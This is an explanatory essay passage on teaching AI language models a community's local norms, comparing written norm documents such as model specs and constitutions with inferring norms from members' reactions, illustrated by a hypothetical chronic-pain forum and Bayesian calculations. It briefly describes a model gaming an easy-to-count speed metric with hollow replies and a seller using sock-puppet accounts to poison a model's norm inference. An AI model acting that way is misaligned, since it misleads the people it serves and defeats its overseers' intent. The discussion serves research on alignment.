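# Inferring a Community's Norms from Interaction versus Writing Them Down in Advance

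## What a local norm is, and two ways to teach one to a model

A local norm is a standard of conduct that a particular group expects its members to follow and enforces through approval or disapproval. Offices, families, hobby clubs and mailing lists all have such norms, most of which are never written down. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now take part in groups like these and have to learn what the other members take for granted. Someone can write the norms down for a model in advance, or the model can infer them from what members do and how they react to one another.

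A hypothetical online support forum serves people who live with chronic pain. A typical post describes a bad night or a dismissive doctor. Members reply with sympathy or similar experiences, and give advice only when the poster asks for it. When a new member writes "have you tried magnesium?", the thread tends to go quiet, or a longtime member points out that the poster didn't ask for advice. The moderators' rules page covers insults, advertising and privacy, but not advice. Most members also sign off with "soft evening", a phrase whose origin nobody remembers, but nobody minds if a post ends without it. With the moderators' permission, a language model will soon join the forum to answer posts when few members are awake.

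General good manners are not enough for a model to follow a local norm. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), a test of models in group chats, describes a group with the opposite norm from this forum's. Its members are college friends who answer bad news with a practical next step or a diagnostic question, and they find a show of sympathy awkward.

### What most people do and what people expect

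The model is a newcomer, meaning a person or model that enters a group without knowing its norms. In the old threads, it will find that hardly anyone gives unasked advice and nearly everyone signs off with "soft evening". Only the restraint about advice is a norm, because members sanction unasked advice. A sanction is any response that penalizes a violation, from open correction to mockery, silence or exclusion. The sign-off is a habit, meaning conduct that is common but that nobody enforces.

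Counting posts can show that most people do something, but not that they are expected to do it, which depends on how members would respond if somebody did otherwise. Suppose that 95 replies in 100 contain no advice. That figure fits equally well whether members are holding back advice or have run out of ideas about pain.

A behaviour can be common without being a social norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people would do whatever their neighbours did. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the entry summarises, people follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). Tooth brushing needs neither belief. A norm can also exist when few people are seen to follow it. The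 anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving Ik hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their prey. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few, and would have missed the norm that the hunters were avoiding by hunting alone.

Reactions are better evidence, though an observer can misread them. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, ask what an AI system would learn from watching the Awá people of Brazil make arrows. The men spend at least four hours a day on the work, use only dark feathers, and smoke even the feathers over a grill. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The evidence that these practices are rules is that the others mock the one man who uses bright feathers and makes arrows 2.3 metres long. But he is also the only man who does not socialise with the village,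 so some of the mockery may be about him rather than his feathers. An observer has to notice the mockery and also work out which behaviour prompted it.

Many sanctions give little help with that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists sanctions ranging from body language and gossip to ostracism and violence. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, point out that people usually sanction by silence, avoidance or exclusion, which often leaves the offender guessing which rule they broke. On the pain forum, advice gets no reply, but a sympathetic post at four in the morning gets none either, so silence alone doesn't show that a post broke a norm.

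### Who enforces a norm, and why together

In *What is Law?* (2011), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast describe how social order can exist without police. A group must share a classification of conduct as wrongful or not, and ordinary members enforce it by penalizing wrongful conduct. Their later paper, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), describes social norms as evaluations that any representative member is expected to hold, which distinguishes them from private opinions.

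Their model has one seller and two buyers, and a buyer can punish the seller only by refusing the next purchase. In an illustrative case, the price is 10, honest delivery costs the seller 5, and the seller values next period's profit at 90 per cent of today's. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 5. If only that buyer stays away for a period, the seller loses 4.5, so cheating pays. If both stay away, the seller loses 9 and cheating no longer pays. Punishment therefore works only when the buyers act together, which requires them to agree on what counts as cheating. Since neither can see the other's private sense of a fair deal, they need a common classification.

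A court or a council of elders can supply a norm, but a norm can also exist without any author, as Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell explain in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The only way to find such a norm is to observe which conduct members choose freely, which tempting conduct they avoid, and which they punish. They give particular weight to punishment by third parties. If the woman who received the magnesium tip snaps back, she may be speaking only for herself, but a bystander objecting on her behalf is much better evidence of a norm. The advice-giver also loses almost nothing if one member ignores him, but he loses the use of the forum if everyone does.

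On this account, a newcomer must learn where the group draws the line and whether members still hold it. It cannot learn either from what the software allows, since the forum will accept a post full of remedies as readily as any other. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a setting where a forbidden move is always possible but brings a public sanction afterwards. The paper compares the model's position to a new employee's first day at a care home, where no document explains when one may change the television channel or how residents line up for snacks.

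### Norms that fit in a sentence and norms that do not

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, call a norm explicit if people can state it as a rule in ordinary language, as they do with laws and proverbs. A norm is implicit if members recognise violations case by case but cannot reduce it to one rule. A common example is how close to stand to someone in conversation. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) notes that moderators work with both kinds. A moderator's sense of what suits a tech-support forum or a comedy forum comes partly from specific rules and partly from knowing how members treat one another and how earlier disruptions ended.

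A norm can be unwritten without being implicit. The pain forum's norm is unwritten, but most of it can be stated in one sentence: members give advice only if the poster asks for it. It is harder to state what counts as asking. Regulars can tell that "does anyone else's medication do this?" is a request for advice and that "I don't know what to do any more" usually isn't, but few of them could explain how they know.

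Leibo and colleagues treat people as if each had a language model in the head, and they distinguish explicit norms from implicit ones by where the model holds them. An explicit norm works while the person has it in mind, as an instruction works while it is in a model's prompt. An implicit norm has been stored through repetition in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They expect people to follow the implicit norm when the two conflict, and they compare this to the way changing a model's weights is more reliable than prompting it. The theory is mainly about people, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a model on a forum would behave.

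### Silly rules

The no-advice norm has an evident purpose, since it spares members remedies they have already tried. Many norms have no such purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it does not, as with a dress code. People may still care deeply about a silly rule. The Awá, for example, associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors. The sign-off "soft evening" is only a habit, but it would become a silly rule if forum members began to ignore anyone who left it out.

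Such rules may help a group by giving its members practice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents who had to decide whether to stay in the group without knowing how many of the others punished violations. Each silly rule gave them another occasion to find out. Groups with many cheap silly rules held together better after a false alarm about enforcement, and they broke up sooner when enforcement really had fallen too low to make membership worthwhile. (When the rules were expensive to uphold, the groups with the most of them collapsed quickly.)

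Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found something similar among agents that learned by trial and error to forage for berries. One colour of berry was poisonous, but the harm came 100 steps later, so the agents had trouble tracing it to its cause. A taboo on that berry, which other agents could enforce, helped them. When a second taboo was added, on a harmless berry, the agents learned to punish violations and comply with the rules more quickly and stably. The benefit appeared in the middle stages of learning. In both studies the researchers fixed the rules, so neither shows that a newcomer learns an unknown norm more easily in a group with many silly rules.

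Silly rules also help testers tell whether a model has learned a local norm or is relying on what it already knew. A model that has read a great deal about support groups might avoid unsolicited advice on general principles, without having noticed anything about this particular forum. It is very unlikely to have read about a community that replaces "because" with "brimble", the kind of norm that Wynn and colleagues use, so if it complies, it has learned the norm on the spot. But real norms often have reasons that help a learner guess them, so a poor score on silly rules may understate how well the same model would do in a real support group.

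These tests are meant to measure normative competence, which Hadfield and her co-authors define in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the conduct that caused them, and adjust. Competence does not guarantee compliance, since a model could understand the forum's norms perfectly and still give advice. Each step can fail separately. The model may mistake the silence after its magnesium tip for a quiet hour. It may recognize the silence as a sanction but attribute it to the missing "soft evening". Or it may correctly attribute the silence to the tip but respond by recommending yoga instead of magnesium, which is still advice.

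### Two approaches, and where each can act

A norm document is a written statement of norms prepared before the model acts, such as forum rules, a content policy, or a developer's constitution. Norm inference is working out a group's norms from its members' conduct and reactions, without being told them. Either can be used at three points.

| Point of action | Norm document | Norm inference |
|---|---|---|
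| In the prompt, the text a model reads before it replies | Moderators paste in their rules | Moderators paste in old threads, and the model works out the norm |
| In training, which changes the weights | The developer trains the model to criticise and revise its answers against written principles | The developer trains the model on replies that members welcomed |
| During the conversation | The model looks up the rules, or a second program checks each draft against them | The model posts, watches the reactions and changes its next reply |

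Training a model against written principles is called Constitutional AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) says this method makes it easier for people to audit and revise the standards a model has learned. Training is a poor fit for a single forum, though, because new weights affect every group the model serves unless somebody maintains a separate copy, whereas a moderator can edit a prompt in a minute. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay goes further and argues that no developer can give a model an up-to-date understanding of a community in advance, because the model has to form that understanding when it acts.

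The two approaches are ends of a range. A moderator who reads a year of threads and then writes "no advice unless asked" has written a document based on observation. In the test by Li and colleagues, the model keeps updating a plain-language statement of the norm and applies the final version to new situations, so its inference produces a very short document.

Anyone choosing a place on that range has to consider how accurately the model will follow the norm. The forum wants a model that withholds advice until a member asks for it, and then gives it. A model can fail at this by following a badly worded rule or by drawing the wrong lesson from good threads. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarises Anthropic's constitution for its models as holding that clear rules are predictable and that judgement can adapt to new situations. Hadfield and Weingast stress that no lawmaker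 foresees every case, and the same is true of anyone writing rules for a model.

The two methods also need different resources. Writing documents takes moderators' time, while inferring norms takes data and computing, and when a model learns by posting, its mistakes affect people who came for comfort. The methods also differ in legitimacy, meaning who had a say in the norms. Members know who wrote the rules page and can argue with them. Norms inferred from members' reactions draw on more people, but nobody voted on them, and the most active members have the most influence.

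The remaining questions concern what can go wrong with the evidence. Old threads may contain cruelty that members applauded. The forum may later decide to welcome unsolicited advice, which would leave both the rules page and the archive out of date. Someone selling supplements would have to get past the moderators to change a written rule, but he could try to mislead a model that learns from the threads by opening ten accounts and having them thank one another for unsolicited tips.

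## Writing the norms down and giving them to a model

The supplement seller's ten accounts would have no effect if the model took its norms from a page that only the moderators can edit. But the moderators would have to write that page first, and a norm that regulars can state in one sentence takes much longer to explain to a newcomer.

### Drafting the advice rule

The moderators begin by collecting material. Their rules page doesn't mention advice, so they read threads where a longtime member corrected somebody, check their record of removed posts, and ask the regulars. The best question for a regular is how other members would react to unsolicited advice, because her own tastes may be unusual.

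A first draft reads, "Don't give advice unless the poster asks for it." That leaves the scope open. A member who writes "a heated blanket got me through January" may be sharing an experience or recommending a blanket. Nor is it clear whether the rule applies in a thread that somebody opened to compare treatments. A second draft deals with both points:

> In public threads, do not suggest treatments, doctors or changes of habit to a member who has not asked for suggestions. You may describe your own pain, but not what relieved it. The rule does not apply in threads labelled "What helps". When a member asks for suggestions, give them.

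The next part of the draft is a set of borderline examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company drafts its public norm document for the GPT models. The drafters write a short prompt close to the line and usually pair it with one response that complies and one that doesn't. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. Writing the plan complies, while first demanding an ethical justification is a violation. The drafters also want each rule to be clear enough that any reader can write a compliant or non-compliant answer to a realistic prompt and a second reader can tell which it is. The moderators can run the same check on their own draft. One of them writes replies to a dozen old posts, another marks each reply as allowed or forbidden, and any disagreement indicates a gap in the text.

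Two posts would probably expose such gaps. In one, a member writes: "Three specialists, eleven drugs, and I'm still awake at four. I'm out of ideas." She hasn't asked for suggestions, though she may be hoping for some. The draft supports both a reply that offers only sympathy and one that treats "out of ideas" as a request.

In the other, a man with a bad back posts that he is having another rotten day. His groin has been numb since breakfast and he can't pass urine. He doesn't ask for anything. These symptoms can be signs of pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, which needs hospital treatment at once, but the draft forbids telling him to go to hospital.

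The emergency is easier to fix than the hint. The moderators add a rule that the model should tell anyone who describes a danger to life or a risk of lasting injury to get medical help, and they give it priority over the advice rule. They will then have to decide whether the new rule covers a racing heart at night, which for some members is a familiar symptom of panic. For the hint, they could have the model ask whether the member wants suggestions or just wants to be heard.

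OpenAI's current Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, handles a similar case in the same way, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). A user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. The model violates the spec if it orders the cake straight away or flatly refuses. It should ask whether he means to make an exception or would rather wait a little. On the forum, though, a model that asked a question like this under every sad post would soon be as tiresome as one that recommended magnesium, so the rule needs another line on when to ask.

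Drafters are tempted to choose examples that everyone already agrees on. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that in many of the examples OpenAI added in October, several considerations all support the same answer, so a reader learns nothing about the difficult cases. For the forum, an example in which somebody answers "my back hurts" with a magnesium tip would have the same fault.

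The last step is to rank the rules that can conflict. As 日本時事新聞 explains, each principle in the Model Spec has one of five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a Root principle. OpenAI sets System rules according to the product and the user's age, and neither users nor developers (the people and businesses that build applications on the model) can change them. Developers can change Developer rules. A user can override a User rule with an explicit instruction, and the model can set aside a Guideline without an instruction if the context makes it clear that it should. A forum needs a much simpler system, but it still needs an explicit order, because "send people in danger to a doctor" and "don't suggest doctors" are both sensible rules and the model can't obey both at once.

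### Delivering it in the prompt

The simplest way to give a model the finished page is to put it in the prompt. For each reply, the forum's software sends the model the moderators' rules, followed by the thread and the new post. The model generates its answer piece by piece, and all of that text influences each piece. An amended rule therefore takes effect with the next reply, but the model retains nothing from earlier replies. If the moderators left something off the page, the model has to infer it from its training or the thread.

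If the page is long, the software can search it for rules that bear on the post and send the model only those. This reduces computation, but if the search misses the emergency rule, the model never receives it. The forum can also use a second program, a classifier that takes the written policy as input, to check each draft before it appears.

Sending everything is risky because models drop instructions as the list grows. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words, each given as a separate instruction. With 500 instructions, the best model followed 68 per cent. The models also tended to favour instructions near the start of the list. Developers have since released much stronger models, and including a keyword takes no judgement, so the figure is a poor guide to how a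 current model would handle a forum page of 20 rules. The result is more of a concern for a workplace that wants to paste in its whole staff handbook. The bias towards early instructions is still a reason to put the emergency rule at the top of the page.

### Delivering it through training

A developer can instead train a model on the document, so that it affects the model's behaviour without being in the prompt. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made this approach well known with *Constitutional AI* (2022), which introduced the method of that name. They started with a model so helpful that it would assist with harmful requests. After it had answered one, they showed it a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 and had it criticise its answer using that principle, then revise the answer. Then they trained the model to produce the revised answers directly.

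In a second stage, the model wrote pairs of answers, and a model judged which answer fitted a principle better. The researchers used these judgements to train a scoring model, and then applied reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. People did not label any answers as harmful or harmless, so their views on harm entered through the principles. If the forum had the resources to do the same, the model would draft "have you tried magnesium?", criticise the draft because nobody had asked for advice, and rewrite it as "that sounds like a miserable night".

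A model trained this way learns to give answers that fit the principles, whether or not it can recall them. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI aimed to teach the text itself. They gave a model a request together with the relevant safety policy, and the model reasoned about the policy before it answered. A second model, which also had the policy, graded the results. The researchers kept the good examples, deleted the policy from the prompts, and trained on what was left. The model learned from these examples to recall the policy and reason from it when the prompt didn't include it. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that could see the policy.

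Both companies have since adopted longer documents that cover much more than harmful requests. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it at several stages of training. Claude helps write the training data, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant and rankings of possible replies. OpenAI has been testing new training methods to teach the values in its updated Spec and has promised to report the results, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

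Other researchers have tried to write down everyday norms in large numbers. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes, Hwang and colleagues had crowdworkers write 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 everyday situations. One rule, for someone who wants to call the police on a neighbour, is that people are expected to report crimes. A rule like that is hard to use without knowing who is acting and where. *NormBank* (2023), by Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, therefore ties each of its 155,000 norms to a setting, such as a restaurant, and to people's roles in it, so that a norm for waiters doesn't automatically apply to customers.

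A developer can train a model on a catalogue of this kind or let the model search it. Either way, the model gets what crowdworkers expect of a type of place. A catalogue might well include the norm that people in a support group should offer sympathy. That norm would help a model on the pain forum but mislead it in the chat that Winiarek and colleagues describe, where the friends find sympathy awkward.

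### The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution on local custom

A forum that puts its own page of norms in the prompt still depends on the developer's norm document, which governs how much weight the model gives the page and what the model does when the page doesn't cover a situation. OpenAI and Anthropic don't try to list the norms of particular communities. They leave those norms to whoever deploys the model and, beyond that, to the model's judgement.

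OpenAI built the October Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Local custom comes under care, which, in Newsroom America's summary, includes following the social and professional norms relevant to the situation. OpenAI's reason is that GPT's work affects people other than the user, such as those who appear in it or rely on it later. GPT needs explicit permission to cause a side effect that harms others more than social convention allows. OpenAI also doesn't want GPT to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, a standard that the pain forum's members would recognise. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation.

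How much a community's customs can change a model's behavior depends on the level of the rule. OpenAI puts tone and style among the Guidelines, so a model can pick up a forum's gentle manner from its threads without any instruction. Truthfulness and objectivity are User-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can change, because the company doesn't want them to drift unnoticed. If most members believe in a discredited cure, the model may adopt the way they talk to one another but not their belief. The October revision left more room for custom in style, since OpenAI deleted most of its detailed style rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the remaining rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

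A new section of the Spec covers what a model may infer from context, including earlier conversations, files and stored memories. Cornelißen (2026) highlights several of its principles in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*: GPT should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, it shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference, and a preference inferred from context never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.

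That last principle can work against the forum's members. Suppose the moderators once wrote "offer practical tips" in the prompt and forgot about it, but members react badly to tips in every thread. The prompt counts as a developer's instruction, so the model should keep offering tips even if it has seen those reactions. The same principle also protects the forum by preventing the supplement seller from using ten grateful accounts to override a written ban.

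Anthropic relies more on character and judgement in its constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts it with the Model Spec, which he regards as a set of duties and rules of action, and thinks the October update made them more different. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator, a business or person who deploys it, much as a new employee treats a manager. Claude should follow a restrictive or unusual instruction without a stated reason if a legitimate business could plausibly have one. If the operator's prompt doesn't cover a case, Claude should be helpful within the spirit of the prompt.

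Some protections for users lie beyond an operator's reach. One of them would settle the case of the man with the numb groin: Claude should point people to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever the operator has written. Even if the moderators forget to add an emergency rule, the developer has supplied something close to one. (A strict reader might object that his life isn't in danger, only his bladder and his legs.)

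Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and to honour existing boundaries, institutions and forms of life. A small forum's norm against giving advice is one such boundary. But a model with this attitude still has to find out that the boundary exists.

### Where a document contradicts itself

Writers of long norm documents unintentionally create conflicts between norms. OpenAI gives an example from the Model Spec, in which one principle forbade lying and another called for warmth. The drafters noticed the conflict and resolved it in the text by specifying that the model should follow norms of politeness but not tell white lies.

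In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for clashes that the drafters of model specs had missed. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between two values a model should respect. For example, a business might ask about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, which sets profit against fairness. They gave these requests to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models diverged sharply on more than 70,000 of them.

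When models from a single developer disagree, the cause can be a fault in the document. Five of the twelve were OpenAI models, which the company had presumably trained towards much the same text, so strong disagreement among them suggests that the text allows more than one reading. On the requests where those five disagreed most, all five broke the Spec 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. The researchers traced many of these cases to contradictions in the Spec. When a request has both a harmless and a harmful use, a model can't always assume that the user has good intentions and also keep to the safety limits. The researchers also had three models judge whether answers complied with the Spec, and the judges agreed only moderately.

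Differences in training could explain some of the divergence. OpenAI has also reorganised the Spec since then, so the numbers don't apply to the current text. Even a small forum could still use the method. Its moderators could give their page to several different models, have each reply to a hundred old posts, and read the posts on which the replies differ most. Those posts would very likely include "I'm out of ideas".

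A clear document doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own documents, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. OpenAI has since released its own set of test scenarios and reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though it attributes part of the improvement to judging old models by recent policies. The company still said in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

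It gives several reasons for the shortfall. Training may lag behind a new version of the text, or may accidentally teach something that contradicts it. No training can cover every situation users bring. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then go wrong in an unfamiliar situation. On the forum, a model could learn to withhold advice because the training posts were sad, then refuse advice to a cheerful member who asks for it, and reply sadly. Putting the text in the prompt avoids the lag, since nobody has to retrain the model, but not the other problems.

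### Cases no document lists

Better drafting can remove contradictions, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that it can't remove gaps. They compare the instructions people give an AI system to a contract. Economists have long held that contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee every situation, can't always say what would be best in the ones they do foresee, and would find it too expensive to write everything down. Someone who pays a worker to carry boxes across a room doesn't mention the vase that might be in the way. The worker walks round it because he fills the gap from norms and laws outside the contract, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase.

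Incomplete instructions can leave a model without guidance on the goals they omit. A model that pursues the goals its instructions mention may also take effort and resources away from the omitted ones. For example, if the moderators measure the model by how quickly it answers night-time posts, because speed is easy to count, it may follow every written rule and still write fast, hollow sympathy that helps nobody.

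The moderators also cannot solve the problem by pointing the model to outside norms, as an employer implicitly does with the worker, because norms and laws have gaps too. Whether "I'm out of ideas" counts as asking for advice may have no answer until a member replies to it and others react, in which case nobody could have written the answer down beforehand.

Reddit is made up of thousands of separately run forums called subreddits, whose moderators enforce many norms that a newcomer would struggle to find in written rules. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits over ten months. They trained a separate program for each subreddit to predict what its moderators would remove, then ran the removed comments through all 100 programs. A comment breaks a site-wide norm if nearly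 all the programs predicted its removal, and a local norm if only a few did.

The researchers found eight norms that held across most of the site. Some, such as the one against racist and homophobic abuse, are what you would expect on a rules page. Others are less obvious. For example, moderators removed comments that told another person they were being too sensitive. The researchers also found norms that groups of subreddits shared, and others specific to one or a few. The study worked from removals and didn't measure what share of these norms the subreddits had written down. It also leaves out whatever members punish by silence, which is most of what they punish on the pain forum. So removals probably understate how much a newcomer has to learn.

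Defenders of written norms accept that the text will be incomplete but argue that it is still useful. A member who dislikes the advice rule, for example, can quote it and ask for an amendment. OpenAI makes the same case for the Spec, arguing that outsiders can tell whether a surprising behaviour is a mistake or a decision, and that the company can't change its policy without changing the text. The October version is the eighth since May 2024, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record changes such as new principles for teenage users and the removal of guidance that only older models needed.

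OpenAI also compares the Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to supplement it. When the "out of ideas" post causes an argument, the forum's moderators could likewise settle it and add the post to the page as an example. Some researchers would like standing institutions to issue such rulings for AI systems. But each ruling comes only after the member whose post prompted it has received the wrong reply.

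A document can also give reasons, which apply to more cases than rules do. The moderators might write: "Members come here to be heard, and remedies they have already tried make them feel that nobody listened." A capable model can work out from that line that a man who needs a hospital should be told so, and that a member who has run out of ideas might welcome a question. But the more a document relies on reasons, the more the result depends on how the model interprets them. The new Spec addresses this danger in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody foresaw, while one that privately decides what people really want replaces their judgement with its own.

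OpenAI's last argument is that greater intelligence won't make such documents unnecessary. A clever enough model can do mathematics without detailed rules, because a proof is right or wrong, but intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. This is persuasive about what a company's model should refuse to do for hundreds of millions of users who disagree, but less so about the pain forum. Its members may never have discussed whether "I'm out of ideas" is a request for advice, but a newcomer who had watched enough of their reactions could make a good guess at how they would react to a tip.

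## Calculating a norm from conduct and reactions

How good that guess can be depends on how much each reply and reaction should change the newcomer's mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, gives an exact answer once the newcomer supplies some numbers. The calculation shows how much a given set of threads can prove and which assumptions the proof needs, though nobody expects a language model to do this arithmetic before it posts.

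### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

The newcomer starts with a list of candidate norms, such as "don't give advice unless asked" and "end every post with 'soft evening'". It compares each candidate with the possibility that there is no norm. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, chose this comparison because several candidates can be true at once, which makes it awkward to divide a single total probability among them. Working with odds avoids the problem:

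P(N | D) / P(¬N | D) = [P(N) / P(¬N)] × [P(D | N) / P(D | ¬N)]

N is the hypothesis that the norm exists, ¬N is the hypothesis that it doesn't, and D is an observation, such as one reply. P(D | N) is the probability of D given N, which here means the probability of seeing that reply if the norm exists. The prior odds, P(N) / P(¬N), are the newcomer's belief before the observation. The likelihood ratio, P(D | N) / P(D | ¬N), is how many times more probable the observation is if the norm exists than if it doesn't. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the newcomer's belief afterwards. Odds of 4 mean a probability of 4/5, or 0.8.

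Suppose, with invented numbers, that the newcomer to the pain forum gives the no-advice norm a prior probability of 0.2, so the prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the norm exists, 95 per cent of replies to people who haven't asked for advice contain none. If it doesn't, 60 per cent contain none, since plenty of members have no remedy to offer. An advice-free reply has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, which raises the probability only from 0.2 to 0.28. The ratios multiply, so ten such replies give a combined ratio of about 99, which raises the odds to about 25 and the probability to about 0.96.

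The figure of 95 per cent can arise when only seven members in eight follow the norm. In the model that Cranefield and colleagues use, an agent either decides to comply or acts as it would have done anyway. If the remaining members ignore the norm but still leave out advice 60 per cent of the time, the total comes to 95 per cent.

A reply without advice is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who usually gives advice. Suppose one member is a physiotherapist who offers tips in nine out of ten replies on other sites. If she replies here without offering any, the ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, about six times the ratio for an ordinary member.

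### Adding the reactions

Suppose that a violation draws a sanction with probability 0.5 if the norm exists and 0.02 if it doesn't. The 0.02 allows for bad tempers and private grudges. Cranefield and colleagues split the larger figure into the probability that somebody notices a violation and the probability that they then object. If members notice 70 per cent of tips and object to 70 per cent of those, they object to 49 per cent of all tips, and the occasional grudge brings the total to about half.

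| Observation | Probability if the norm exists | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member replies without advice | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 |
| The newcomer gives advice and draws a sanction | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 |
| The newcomer gives advice and nobody minds | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Another member gives advice and draws a sanction | 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.40 × 0.02 | 3.1 |
| Another member gives advice and nobody minds | 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.40 × 0.98 | 0.06 |

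The reaction to the newcomer's own mistake is the most informative evidence. The newcomer didn't know the norm and would have recommended magnesium whether or not the norm existed, so its post isn't evidence either way. A single sanction is as strong evidence of the norm as seven replies that give no advice.

A regular's tip is different because regulars know the forum and would rarely give the tip if the norm existed. The tip alone therefore cuts the odds that the norm exists to an eighth. If someone then sanctions the regular, the odds rise 25-fold, to about 3.1 times what they were before the tip. If the others let the tip pass, their silence lowers the odds further. A newcomer who was 96 per cent sure of the norm would be 61 per cent sure after one such unsanctioned tip and 9 per cent sure after a second.

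A newcomer can also use ignored violations to tell a habit from a norm. If the newcomer applied the same numbers to the sign-off "soft evening", ten signed posts would make it look like a norm, but two unsigned posts that nobody minded would make that very unlikely.

On the forum, a regular's tip would lower the newcomer's belief from 0.2 to 0.03, and an objection would raise it to 0.44. People's beliefs seem to move in the same directions. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, gave 200 American participants two short stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who has been watching, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. On average, participants thought a tray-return norm less likely after Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey objected. Their average answers had a correlation of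 0.94 with those of a Bayesian model in which norms affect both what people want and what they do. However, many participants were sure of the norm before they saw anybody act, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people learn an unfamiliar one.

Language models seem to use the evidence less evenly. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the models' stated beliefs improved most after their own violations and hardly at all after they watched others comply.

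The calculation in the table also works only if the newcomer knows what a sanction was for, and Wynn and colleagues point out that sanctions often come without a stated reason. If the magnesium post also lacked the sign-off "soft evening", one cold reply multiplies the odds of both candidate norms by 25. The newcomer can't tell the two norms apart until they see how the group responds to advice with the sign-off, or to sympathy without it.

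Cranefield and colleagues tested the combined method on simulated travellers moving around a map of 35 points under seven hidden norms. After it had watched 20 journeys by travellers who rarely broke the norms, about 65 per cent of the learner's own journeys complied with them. An earlier method that looked only for sanctions managed 45 per cent, and also ruled out most of the journeys the norms allowed. One that assumed near-perfect compliance managed none. (What happens when members break their norms often is a question for a later section.)

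### Agents that assume everyone shares the same norms

A newcomer can treat replies from ten members as evidence about one norm only if the members share that norm. Otherwise, each reply is evidence only about the norm of the member who gave it. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built the assumption of shared norms into simulated agents to test how well they could learn with it. The agents are planning programs, not language models. They learn from conduct alone because none of them punishes another.

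The setting is a small grid world adapted from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from Google DeepMind. An agent gains 1 point for each apple it eats and loses 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when other apples are around them and more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt, so some agent has to spend time cleaning it. Markings show which land belongs to whom, but agents can still enter land that isn't theirs. Each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some norms apply to only one of these roles.

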